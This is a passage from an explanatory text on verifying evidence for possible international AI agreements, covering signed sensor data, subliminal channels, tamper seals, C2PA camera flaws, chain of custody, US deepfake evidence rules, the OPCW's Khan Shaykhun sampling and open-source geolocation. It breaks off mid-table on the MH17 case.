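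A flag alone would not justify a public accusation of forgery in any of these rows. An inspector who has to state a finding needs evidence that other people can check, such as the unedited original or a watermark that several laboratories can read. For example, DW based its case against a supposed satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar on a visible AI watermark and on smoke that did not look as it would from orbit. It also mentioned that a detection tool had given the picture a 73% score, but warned that such tools produce false positives. An inspector who finds no sign of forgery can report that, but should not call the file authentic.

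Detectors are most useful for deciding what to examine first. In the invented example, the inspector can send 67 files to specialists immediately, and only 2 forgeries remain among the other 933. The inspector can also run a detector on any published file, even if the accuser refuses to share the original recording. Detectors also catch careless forgers, including those who forget that their generator adds a watermark.

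A state with weeks to prepare can run its forgery through the public detectors and release only a version that passes. Against such a forger, a clean result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so premise 2 largely holds for an examiner who has only the file. An inspector could keep a detector secret so that forgers cannot practise against it, but would then struggle to show a doubtful third government the basis for the finding.

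## Signing data at the moment it is recorded

An inspector who chooses the recording instrument beforehand can have it sign its data as it records them. Such data are easier to authenticate than a loose file, which an examiner can rarely show to be genuine. Gustavus Simmons, working at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out how to do this for a ban on nuclear tests.

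### A seismometer on the host's soil

An inspector wants seismometers inside the host's territory to detect small underground explosions. The host controls the ground around each instrument and the line that carries its data, so the inspector fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. The host also fears that a foreign instrument is sending home something besides ground movements.

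*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the message is a 48-digit binary number. The sensor adds sixteen zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 digits together, using a secret key it shares with the inspector. The inspector decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. If the host altered the encrypted message without knowing the key, the decrypted number is effectively random and has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in sixteen zeros.

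But now the host cannot read what the sensor is sending. In a system with one shared key, the inspector gives the host the key to each message just after the message is sent. The host can then confirm that the message contained only the agreed data, but any secret in it has already left the country. The inspector can't release the key earlier because the same key also encrypts, so the host could use it to forge messages.

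A shared key also lets the inspector forge data. Suppose the inspector shows a third government a correctly encrypted record of an explosion, and the host replies that the inspector wrote it. The third government can't tell who is right, because either holder of the key could have produced the record. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) makes the same point about passwords: if two parties know one, either might have supplied it.

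### Separate keys for signing and checking

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and knowing the decrypting key does not reveal the encrypting key. The sensor keeps the encrypting key secret. The host receives the decrypting key before the sensor sends anything, so it can read each message before forwarding it. Without the encrypting key, the host cannot forge a message that the inspector would accept.

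Later designs usually leave the data readable and attach a digital signature, which has the same effect. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990), describes how this would work under a test ban between the United States and the Soviet Union. A tamper-proof module inside each seismometer signs every block of data, and the data go to both countries and perhaps to a United Nations site.

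A third government might still suspect that the inspector, who built the module, kept a copy of its secret key. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons addressed this by chaining several authentication systems together, one from each participant. Each participant has to trust only the system it contributed, and a forgery would require all of them to collude.

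An American module, a Soviet module and one from a neutral country could all sign the same block of data automatically, before anyone has looked at it. The United States could forge the American signature but not the Soviet one, so the Soviet Union would find it hard to disown a record of an explosion that carried a valid Soviet signature.

### Messages hidden in a signature

Even when the host can read all the data, the signature itself can carry a hidden message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It exists because some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, and the signer can choose among them.

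A method by Taher Elgamal shows how, here with toy numbers. The numbers 23 and 5 are public. The signer's secret key is 7, and the signer publishes 17, which is the remainder when 5 to the power of 7 is divided by 23. To sign the number 16, which was the toy hash of the router log, the signer takes these steps:

1. Pick a random number *r* that shares no factor with 22.
2. Raise 5 to the power of *r*, divide by 23 and call the remainder *x*.
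3. Find a number *y* for which 7*x* + *ry* leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 22.

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. To check it, anyone can multiply 17ˣ by xʸ and divide by 23. The remainder must be 3, the same as for 5¹⁶. If the signer picks *r* = 3, the signature is 10 and 4. If the signer picks *r* = 5, it is 20 and 6. Both pass the host's check, so a sensor could use the first to mean "no" and the second to mean "yes". With numbers of realistic size, only somebody who knows the secret key can work out *r*. Simmons calculated that the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

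Even a very short hidden message could do damage. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons discovered the problem in a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles. The United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a sealed unit in each silo, containing a Soviet cryptographic module, would report whether a missile was there without revealing which silo was answering. Ten hidden bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so the replies could have revealed every missile's position. The National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. A reader of the blog doubted that Simmons had remembered the treaty's missile limits correctly.

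One remedy is a signing method that allows only one valid signature per message. The router's toy signature, which raised the hash to the power of 59, is one example.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring system already operates. Engineers at Sandia did early work on signing monitoring data. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a signing module they had built by 1992, and *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public keys for treaties with many parties. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a 1999 test in which engineers signed data at a station that measures airborne radioactivity and checked the signatures at a data centre.

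They also signed the commands that the data centre sent to the station, as Draelos had advised in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*. Without signed commands, a forger could impersonate the data centre and, for example, order a station to change its settings. The station would then produce misleading data and sign it as usual.

The full CTBT monitoring network is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009, *Putting the CTBT into practice*), and its data are signed at the source. Ordinary earthquake sensors are much easier to attack. The trade publication GCN reported in 2021 that Greek researchers had intercepted and altered data from several common models in a laboratory, and that the treaty network's encrypted connections would make such an attack very difficult.

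Signature methods also become less secure over time. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues explain in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that the network adopted its first signature standard in 1999. Cryptographers later found weaknesses in the hash function, and the 1,024-bit keys became too short to be secure. The treaty organisation has therefore begun moving to a newer algorithm, which it tested at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. Changing a station's algorithm protects only its new data. To protect old records, an archive has to time-stamp them with a stronger method while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

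Both standards belong to the same family as Elgamal's method and normally use a random number for each signature. A host worried about hidden messages therefore has to examine how the signing device picks that number.

The network also differs from Simmons's original problem in who looks after the keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course held in April 2026, taught operators to generate key pairs and install the certificates that identify them. States nominate the participants. The stations use small hardware devices meant to prevent secret keys from being copied, but staff who answer to the host may have physical access to them. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence against tampering on the way to the data centre, but weaker evidence against tampering at the station.

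### Seals and cameras

The IAEA has to monitor nuclear material for months between visits. Its inspectors close containers and instrument cabinets with tamper-indicating seals, which are supposed to reveal entry but can't prevent it. The agency's traditional metal seal has a pattern of random scratches inside its cap. Technicians photograph the scratches before issuing the seal and check them against the photograph when an inspector returns the seal. A host that breaks the seal would have to copy the scratches onto a replacement to hide the break. The agency's surveillance cameras sign their images and sit in sealed housings.

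Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) report in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that their team studied hundreds of kinds of seal over 15 years, including some in nuclear use, and found a quick way to defeat every one with simple tools. Defeating a seal meant removing it and resealing the container with the original or a counterfeit without anyone noticing. Most of the attacks had practical countermeasures, but these required more training and longer inspections than most security programmes would pay for.

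This weakens the signature too, because the seal protects the secret key. A host that gets inside the housing unnoticed can copy the key or replace the readings before the instrument signs them. Pierson and Robertson describe such systems as brittle, meaning they fail completely once the secret is exposed.

Johnston and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the damage. The first is a seal that stores a secret number from the day the inspector installs it and erases the number when it detects tampering. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering, and an intruder can remove that evidence or cover it with a fresh counterfeit. To hide tampering with the proposed seal, the intruder would have to restore the erased number without ever having seen it.

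The second encodes each digit of a reading with its own random substitution table. One table might turn a 1 into a 2, and the next might turn a 6 into an 8. The instrument erases each table after using it once, and the inspector keeps a copy. Suppose the host breaks in on Friday to rewrite Thursday's data. He knows Thursday's true digits and how the instrument encoded them, but the tables he would need to encode different digits are gone. He has to guess, with a 1 in 9 chance for each digit he changes. Changing ten digits would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

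The drawback is that the inspector, who has all the tables, could forge anything. The method would reassure an inspector about a host, but in a public dispute a third government could not rule out forgery by the inspector, which is the same problem a shared key has. A system could get both benefits by replacing its signing key every hour and erasing the old one, if the erasure works.

### Checking the instrument as well as its data

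*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes authenticating data from authenticating equipment. Authenticating data means confirming that they came from the specified equipment in the agreed period and that nobody altered them afterwards, while authenticating equipment means confirming that its hardware and software report accurately what is there. A radiation detector rigged to always report "no warhead" can still sign that report with a valid key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the report is true.

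The second task is hardest when the host supplies the instrument. This may happen when inspectors verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads, since the detector would record secret details of the design. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the host will provide and handle the equipment, and that no part that has recorded classified information may leave the country. The inspector can therefore never take apart the detector that made the measurement.

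Random selection partly solves this problem. The host presents several supposedly identical detectors, and the inspector picks one to use and others to take home and dismantle. Suppose there are ten, and the inspector dismantles three. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector is certain to find out. The host's best plan is to rig two and hope that the inspector uses one of them and dismantles neither. That works 13% of the time, while 53% of the time the inspector dismantles at least one rigged detector.

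Those odds hold only if nobody swaps a detector after the inspector has chosen. Hauck and colleagues drew on psychologists' research into stage magic and found several ways a host could cheat. People often miss a change to an object when they are distracted, so a host could swap detectors during a fire alarm, a medical emergency or the arrival of a birthday cake. A host could also influence the choice by setting a tight schedule and putting the preferred detector within easy reach. They advise, among other things, sealing each item as soon as the inspector selects it, which brings back the weaknesses of seals.

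*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device then in development for warhead monitoring that combines some of these protections. It uses secret and public keys to check that data came from authentic sensors, and then signs the data. The host reviews the signed data and can black out sensitive parts before passing it on, without casting doubt on the rest. The inspector still has to authenticate the box itself. Inspectors would also have to authenticate AI chips that sign statements about the software they are running, since the host owns the chips and may have had them for years.

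### Signed photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for civilian photographs, video and other media. Anyone can change a photograph's ordinary metadata, such as its date, without leaving a verifiable trace, as heise online's *Photo news* points out. A C2PA camera records a hash of the image and statements about its origin, such as the camera model and the time, and signs this record with a secret key. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds and signs a record of the edit.

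A viewer can load the file into a checking program, which recomputes the hash and tests the signature. To identify the key's holder, the program uses a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted issuer that a public key belongs to a particular holder. If the issuer learns that a key is unsafe, it can revoke the certificate, and a program that checks for revocations will then stop accepting the key. The viewer therefore relies on the issuer, which for a camera may be the manufacturer.

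Security cameras have a comparable standard. Under ONVIF's *MediaSigning Spec v2606*, a camera regularly signs a list of the hashes of all frames recorded since its last signature. If someone cuts a few seconds out of the video, the remaining frames no longer match the list, so the method protects completeness within a recording as well as authenticity.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks a user, Adam Horshack, made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with a camera that could not sign, then moved the memory card to one that could. The signing camera has a mode that lays a new exposure over an existing image. He chose the graphic as the first image and took the second with the lens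 cap on, which added only black. The camera signed the combination, and a public verification tool accepted it as genuine, according to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms that Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued.

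The data authentication worked, since the file did come from that camera and nobody had altered it afterwards. The equipment authentication failed because the camera would sign material that had never passed through its lens, although nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Revoking the certificates was probably the only safe response, but it also left every honest photograph that owners had signed with them without a trusted signature. A government that had based an accusation on one of those photographs would have had to start again with other evidence.

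### A sound sensor and a false scene

Nikon could in principle correct the camera's software. It is harder to guard against a staged scene recorded by a sensor with no fault. For example, a host could put a photograph of an undisturbed storeroom in front of a surveillance camera, which would then sign a true image of the photograph every few minutes while workers emptied the room. Simmons's 1988 paper excludes this case by assuming that the only way to deceive is to manipulate the data.

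In the grid case, State A could do the equivalent by connecting a computer to its own network, giving it addresses that belong to State B's data centre, and having it open exactly the connections that A complains of. A sealed router with an uncompromised key would count them correctly and sign the log. The signature would rule out a forged log, so B would have to argue that A had faked the traffic.

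This matters less when a convincing scene is hard to stage, and for a seismometer it is very hard. A heavy machine beside one station can shake the ground there, but waves from a real explosion also reach other stations. At 8 kilometres per second, a typical speed for the fastest waves over long distances, they would arrive after 75 seconds at a station 600 kilometres away and after 150 seconds at one 1,200 kilometres away. A forger would need a suitable shaking device at each station, all timed to fit a single point of origin. Coxhead and Jepsen note that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. That also makes an explosion difficult to hide, since the host would have to suppress its effects at stations it doesn't control.

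A camera is easier to fool because it has a single viewpoint, though extra measurements help a little. According to heise online, cameras that follow the C2PA standard often store their autofocus distances. If someone photographs a landscape on a screen, these distances may show that everything in it was equally far away. The forger would then have to build a scene with depth or feed the camera false distances.

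An inspector can also make the scene unpredictable. Omura describes a way to identify an aircraft by radio, in which the operator sends a random number that the aircraft must sign and return. An inspector could adapt this by installing lamps in the storeroom and switching them on remotely at random moments. A printed photograph placed in front of the camera would fail this test immediately, but a screen connected to a fast video generator might pass. The inspector would therefore want lamps whose light falls on real objects, a second camera at another angle, and a strict limit on the delay between switching on a lamp and seeing its light in the video.

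State A's router log has no distance or light to check, so the best test is a second signed record from equipment that A cannot access, such as a router belonging to the telephone company or to B's data centre. If B's router signed traffic counts that night showing no connections to A, both routers may still be working properly, and somebody may have staged the traffic at a point between them.

### What a missing signature implies

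As more cameras sign what they record, people may begin to distrust unsigned recordings. A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when a larger share of genuine recordings are signed. Suppose a video has an even chance of being genuine, and forgers can never obtain a valid signature. If only 2% of genuine videos are signed, a missing signature lowers the chance that the video is genuine from 50% to 49.5%. If 90% are signed, the chance falls to 9%.

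An unsigned recording may still be genuine. The witness who filmed an attack may own an old phone, or may have removed the signature because it could help the authorities identify the device. A guilty host could also save an incriminating signed photograph in a format that removes the signature, circulate that copy and point out that it is unsigned. An inspector should therefore ask for the original before drawing any conclusion from an unsigned copy.

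An agreement can make a missing signature more informative by requiring the instruments it covers to sign everything they record. Suppose stations normally lose 1% of their data to power cuts and broken equipment, but a host that tests a weapon always cuts off the nearest station. If other stations detect a suspicious tremor, a gap in the nearest station's data at that minute is 100 times as likely if the host tested a weapon as if it didn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. The gap still doesn't show what happened, just as signed images from earlier months couldn't show what happened after Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022. But the agreement could require the host to admit a repair team within days, so cutting off a sensor would bring inspectors to the site.

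## Chain of custody for files and samples

Most machines that record an AI incident will not sign their data, because nobody expected to need them as evidence. An investigator who obtains such a machine cannot authenticate the data already on it, but can make later changes detectable. This requires a chain of custody, the documented sequence of everyone who held an item from collection to judgment. A complete chain shows that the item has not changed since collection, but not that it was genuine then.

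Suppose the router on State A's grid network really counted 12, 4 and 7 connections, and A's operator changed the 4 to 40 the day before an investigator arrived. The toy hash of the log is 16 when the investigator copies it and at every later check. The chain of custody is perfect even though the log is false. The hash before the edit would have been 41, so if someone had time-stamped the log's hash on the night of 3 March, the mismatch would expose the change.

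### From a running server to a working copy

Suppose State B lets an investigator take a server from the data centre where the connections supposedly began. The investigator would usually follow ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence.

The investigator first photographs the machine, notes how far its clock is from the correct time, and cuts its network connections so that nobody can erase it remotely. Switching it off immediately could be a mistake, because that erases its working memory, which may hold the key to an encrypted disk or the latest actions of an AI agent. Copying the memory of a running machine changes it slightly, so under the standard the investigator records any unavoidable change, who made it and why.

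The investigator next connects the disk through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the disk but not alter it, and copies every bit, including areas that hold deleted files. If the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original, the two are identical. The investigator should give that hash to B's representative immediately, because someone who holds both the disk and the only record of its hash could change both. Some solid-state drives erase deleted data on their own whenever they have power, so a later mismatch does not always mean tampering.

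From then on, a written record shows who had access to the disk, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. Analysts work on a copy and leave the original alone, so anyone who doubts their findings can repeat the work on another copy.

The procedure suits a single server better than a large data centre, where one AI system may run on thousands of machines that the host can't shut down. The standard allows investigators to copy only selected files when a full copy is impractical. But if B's engineers choose the files, they could leave out the machine that matters, even if the custody record is flawless.

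### The threshold in American courts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence are useful even though a dispute between A and B would probably never reach an American court. They set out how much a party must show before a court will consider a file, and judges have begun applying such rules to alleged deepfakes.

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) calls this a low standard. Testimony from somebody who recognises the item usually meets it, and a gap in custody often just gives the jury a reason to trust the item less. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate has been able to replace live testimony for records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results (Rule 902(13)) and for data copied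 from a device (Rule 902(14)). For copied data, the certificate normally states that the hashes of the copy and the original match. Neither certificate shows that the contents are true, and the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

A federal case in Texas shows how little chain of custody can do about evidence forged before investigators receive it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which helped get a person indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. Even a careful custody log would have started too late to record the fabrication, because agents could only begin logging the material once the informant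 handed it over.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, the forgery was crude enough for the judge to recognise. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another video of the same woman and found a different accent and rhythm of speech, a robotic manner and mouth movements that did not match the words. She also used the file's metadata, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's AI features could not explain the video's oddities because they arrived with iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). Kolakowski dismissed the case as a penalty. She remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine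 them (quoted in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Courts disagree about what can authenticate a video when part of its history is missing. In *State v. Amyda*, police never found the device that had recorded a video of sexual abuse, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that Iowa's Supreme Court accepted this as authentication because the defendant had offered no evidence that this particular video was manipulated. In February 2026, New York's highest court had rejected, by four votes to three, videos offered as proof of child abuse, even though they showed the room's real furniture. The majority reasoned that most fabricated videos start from real pictures of real places, and noted that a person who had held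 the videos was technically skilled. A dissenting judge objected that anybody could now demand expert testimony just by saying "deepfake".

Matching details are useful evidence when the likely forgers could not have known them. A stranger would struggle to reproduce the details of a private bedroom, but someone who lived there would not. Similarly, a recording that correctly shows the inside of B's data centre would count for little if A's intelligence service already had photographs of it.

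### Draft rules for deepfakes and machine output

The committee that Furman chairs has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether AI fabricated an item of evidence. The party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did so, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely authentic than not. A witness's recognition of the item would not ordinarily be enough to meet that burden, because a good fake can fool a witness.

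If such a rule governed the grid case, B's bare denial would fail at the first step. But B might be unable to offer more than a denial, because A holds the router. In September 2026, the committee's reporter proposed a list of possible grounds for a challenge, which would help B. According to Brinsa, the list includes gaps in custody that gave somebody an opportunity to tamper, and the absence of the original file where a party offers only a derived copy. B could then cite A's refusal to hand over the router as part of its challenge.

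Rule 901(c) is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to amend the rules for now, because courts had seen few deepfake disputes. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey that January said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That count excludes fakes that nobody challenged. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 55% of the judges who had not encountered such a challenge wanted to amend the rules, compared with only 5 of the 15 who had. When the committee heard from a panel of experts on 15 October, the text was still an unapproved working draft.

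A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns output that everybody agrees a machine produced. If a police officer with no expertise reported that a detector had scored a video as 86% likely to be fake, the party relying on that score would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. After public comments, the committee redrafted the rule to ordinarily require an expert, then held it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rulemaking project.

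### How chemical weapons inspectors handle samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to convince governments, some of which will want to reject its results, so its procedures also guard against suspicion of its own inspectors and laboratories.

When inspectors visit a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. If inspectors later presented a vial containing a nerve agent, an innocent host could have its own portion tested. The inspectors put their portion in a container with a numbered, tamper-indicating seal, record each handover and take it to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there check the seals and divide the sample.

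The convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. These are national laboratories that must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. The OPCW sends control samples along with the real ones. Some controls are blanks with no relevant chemical, others are spiked with a known amount of one, and the OPCW does not tell the laboratories which is which. If a laboratory reports sarin in a blank, it has contaminated its equipment or is inventing results. A laboratory's negative results are unreliable if it misses sarin in a spiked control.

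Splitting a sample between two laboratories protects against errors and dishonesty in the laboratory. If each laboratory wrongly reports sarin in 2% of clean samples, for unrelated reasons, both will do so for the same sample about once in 2,500 samples. But if somebody added sarin to the soil before the inspectors received it, both laboratories would correctly find it. Only custody that starts at the place of collection protects against this kind of tampering.

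### Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. An OPCW fact-finding mission investigated but judged the town too dangerous to visit, so it had to rely on people who had left and on samples that others supplied.

| Samples | Where OPCW custody began | What could have happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and tissue from three dead victims | At the autopsies, in a neighbouring country | The victims met the poison somewhere other than Khan Shaykhun |
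| Soil and animal remains from organisations working in opposition areas | At the handover | Somebody added sarin or collected the material elsewhere |
| Material from the site that the Syrian government supplied | At the handover | Somebody switched or spiked it on its way to the government |

Team members attended the autopsies, so those samples would have been hard to swap. Two designated laboratories found signs of "sarin or a sarin-like substance" in them, and two others found the same in samples from seven hospital patients. The wording is cautious because one common test cannot distinguish sarin from a close relative. Sarin loses its fluorine atom when it binds to an enzyme in the blood. The test adds fluoride, which pulls the poison off the enzyme and rebuilds it as sarin, even if the original poison was a relative that had lost a different atom.

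The soil had a much weaker chain of custody, and opposition groups had a motive to add sarin to it. The Syrian government had the opposite motive, yet its laboratory also reported sarin in the material the government gave the OPCW. That result would be surprising if no sarin had been present at the site. The two sets of samples were not fully independent, because the government did not control the town and also relied on someone to bring its material out, but a forger would still have had to get sarin into both.

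Agreement that sarin was present did not establish who had released it. Syria and Russia argued that opponents of the government had staged the attack, and sarin in the soil would be consistent with either a staged release or a bomb dropped from an aircraft. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, a United Nations and OPCW body with a mandate to identify those responsible, took up the question.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism examined how the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun had been made. Syria's weapons programme had stored a precursor called DF, which produces sarin when mixed with isopropyl alcohol. The OPCW had kept samples of the DF that Syria gave up in 2014. Laboratories compared impurities in those samples with traces from Khan Shaykhun and found the same markers, including hexafluorophosphate, a by-product of the way Syria had made its DF. In its October 2017 report, the mechanism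 concluded that the sarin had very probably been made with precursor from Syria's original stockpile. A forger would have needed either some of that stockpile or a close copy of the process used to make it.

Another marker, hexamine, was less useful. Syria had used it to absorb the acid that forms when the ingredients mix, but manufacturers also use it to make explosives and solid fuel tablets, so it could have reached a battlefield in other ways.

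Russian officials objected that the OPCW had abandoned its own principle of unbroken custody. In 2013 an OPCW spokesman had indeed said that the organisation would test only samples its own inspectors had gathered. Critics also argued that rebels might have stolen precursor or copied the Syrian recipe, and complained that the investigators took no samples when they visited the airbase from which the attack had allegedly come. The mechanism itself reported that hospital records put 57 patients' admissions before the attack, and that one person's urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative. It could not determine whether the admission times reflected staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos.

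These objections affect different findings. The missing custody records weaken the soil evidence but hardly affect the autopsy samples. Theft would explain the impurities, but the sarin would still have come from Syria's stock. The finding that sarin was used is therefore very strong, and the link to the stockpile is fairly strong. The mechanism said it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible, but that conclusion also depended on the crater, witnesses and evidence about aircraft, which no chemical sample could replace. Russia rejected the conclusion and blocked an extension of the mechanism's mandate. Unbroken custody might not have ended the argument, since OPCW inspectors reached the site of another attack, in Douma in 2018, and a long dispute still followed.

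### From vials to files

Forging evidence of a nerve agent attack requires obtaining the agent, which is difficult and dangerous, and the agent's impurities can reveal where it came from. A router log is easy to edit and has no comparable physical trace of its origin. Two sets of soil samples from rival suppliers were informative partly because sarin is so hard to get. Two matching text files could be copies of one forgery, unless their holders can show that they recorded the data separately.

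Files have an advantage over physical samples because copying does not use them up. Laboratories may have only a few millilitres of a victim's blood, and sarin breaks down in the soil. But an investigator can give ten parties complete, identical copies of a disk, and a hash will show if any of them changes even one bit. Investigators who collect material online preserve it in a similar way under the Berkeley Protocol, a guide that the UN human rights office helped produce.

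The split sample is therefore the most useful practice to borrow. When the investigator copies B's server, B could keep one copy, a neutral laboratory a second and A a third. B would object that its server contains trade secrets or military data, so the investigator could encrypt A's copy and leave the key with the laboratory. A could not read its copy, but could produce it if B and the laboratory later presented a different version. Giving A only a hash of the data would also expose a change, but the data could not be recovered from the hash if the other copies disappeared.

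Blind controls are harder to use with files than with physical samples. An inspector could send a forensic laboratory the disputed log along with several others, some untouched and some with known edits, to measure how often the laboratory was wrong. Vials of soil look much alike, but examiners who had read the news would recognise a log of connections to A's grid. To prevent this, the inspector would have to change the names, addresses and dates consistently in every file without creating new signs of editing.

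The DF that the OPCW had kept since 2014 was valuable because nobody could have prepared it for the 2017 dispute. An AI agreement could create a similar reference by requiring hosts to deposit hashes of their AI systems with a neutral body before any incident. Investigators who found a copy of an AI system on A's grid network could then check whether its hash matched one that B had deposited. A match would be evidence that the system was B's, but a mismatch would not clear B, because changing a single bit of the system changes its hash. B could also respond to a match as critics responded to the chemical markers, by arguing that somebody had stolen the system.

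## Corroboration by open-source investigation

A chain of custody begins when an investigator receives an item, so it cannot expose a forgery made earlier. Open-source investigators try to detect such forgeries by comparing the item with other public material, such as residents' videos, commercial satellite images, company filings and old web pages. They look for corroboration, meaning support for a claim from sources that one forger could not have produced together.

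### Fixing the place and time of a recording

Suppose someone posts a video online and says it shows smoke rising from an electricity substation in State A on 3 March. An investigator first searches for the earliest copy, usually by running still frames through image search engines. If somebody posted the same footage in February, it can't show an event in March. Many fakes fail this test, because reusing old footage takes less work than generating new footage. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, the analyst Tal Hagin saw people recycling footage of missile strikes, as Tuquero reported in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (2026). Finding the earliest copy also helps because the first person to post a video may have filmed it and still have the original file.

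To establish where an image was taken, the investigator compares the fixed features in it with satellite images and street-level photographs. A water tower beside two chimneys might match twenty towns, but adding a bend in the road and the shape of one roof may narrow the match to a single location.

Two photographs can also locate something that neither photographer was near. If one camera shows smoke rising due south, and a second camera 10 kilometres west of the first shows it exactly south-east, the two lines of sight cross 10 kilometres south of the first camera. An error of two degrees in the second direction would move the crossing point by about 700 metres.

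Shadows help establish the time of day a video was filmed. A 3-metre post casts a 4-metre shadow when the sun is 37 degrees above the horizon. In eastern Ukraine in mid-July, that happens about 3 hours and 50 minutes before and after solar noon, and the direction of the shadow distinguishes morning from afternoon. Misjudging the angle by two degrees shifts the estimated time by about 12 minutes. Shadows are much less useful for establishing the date, because the sun takes almost the same path the next day. Weather records can exclude some dates, for example if the video shows a clear sky and the nearest station recorded rain.

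Separate recordings of the same event should also agree with each other. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a camera 2 kilometres from an explosion records the bang about 6 seconds after the flash, and a camera 1 kilometre away records it after about 3 seconds. Someone forging both videos would have to get both delays right.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Investigators who want a court to accept open-source evidence usually follow the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. Its six phases are online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis (Fortuna, *Berkeley Protocol*, 2025).

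Investigators collect and preserve a post before verifying it because it may be deleted while they are checking it. They save the file and the page around it, record the web address and the time, and then hash and copy the file as they would with a seized disk.

OHCHR explains that prosecutors must typically establish an item's authenticity and chain of custody before a court will admit it, and that information collected unsoundly is unreliable for establishing facts. According to AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol*, investigators following the protocol should also decide early what kind of proceeding their work is for. The protocol is guidance and does not bind any court.

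### Russia's evidence on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The American and Ukrainian governments said the missile came from a Buk, an anti-aircraft system mounted on a tracked vehicle. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry suggested at a press conference that Ukraine was responsible. *Russia's Colin Powell Moment* (2015), published by the open-source investigation website Bellingcat, describes the ministry's four main claims and how outsiders tested them.

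| Russian claim, 21 July 2014 | What outsiders checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
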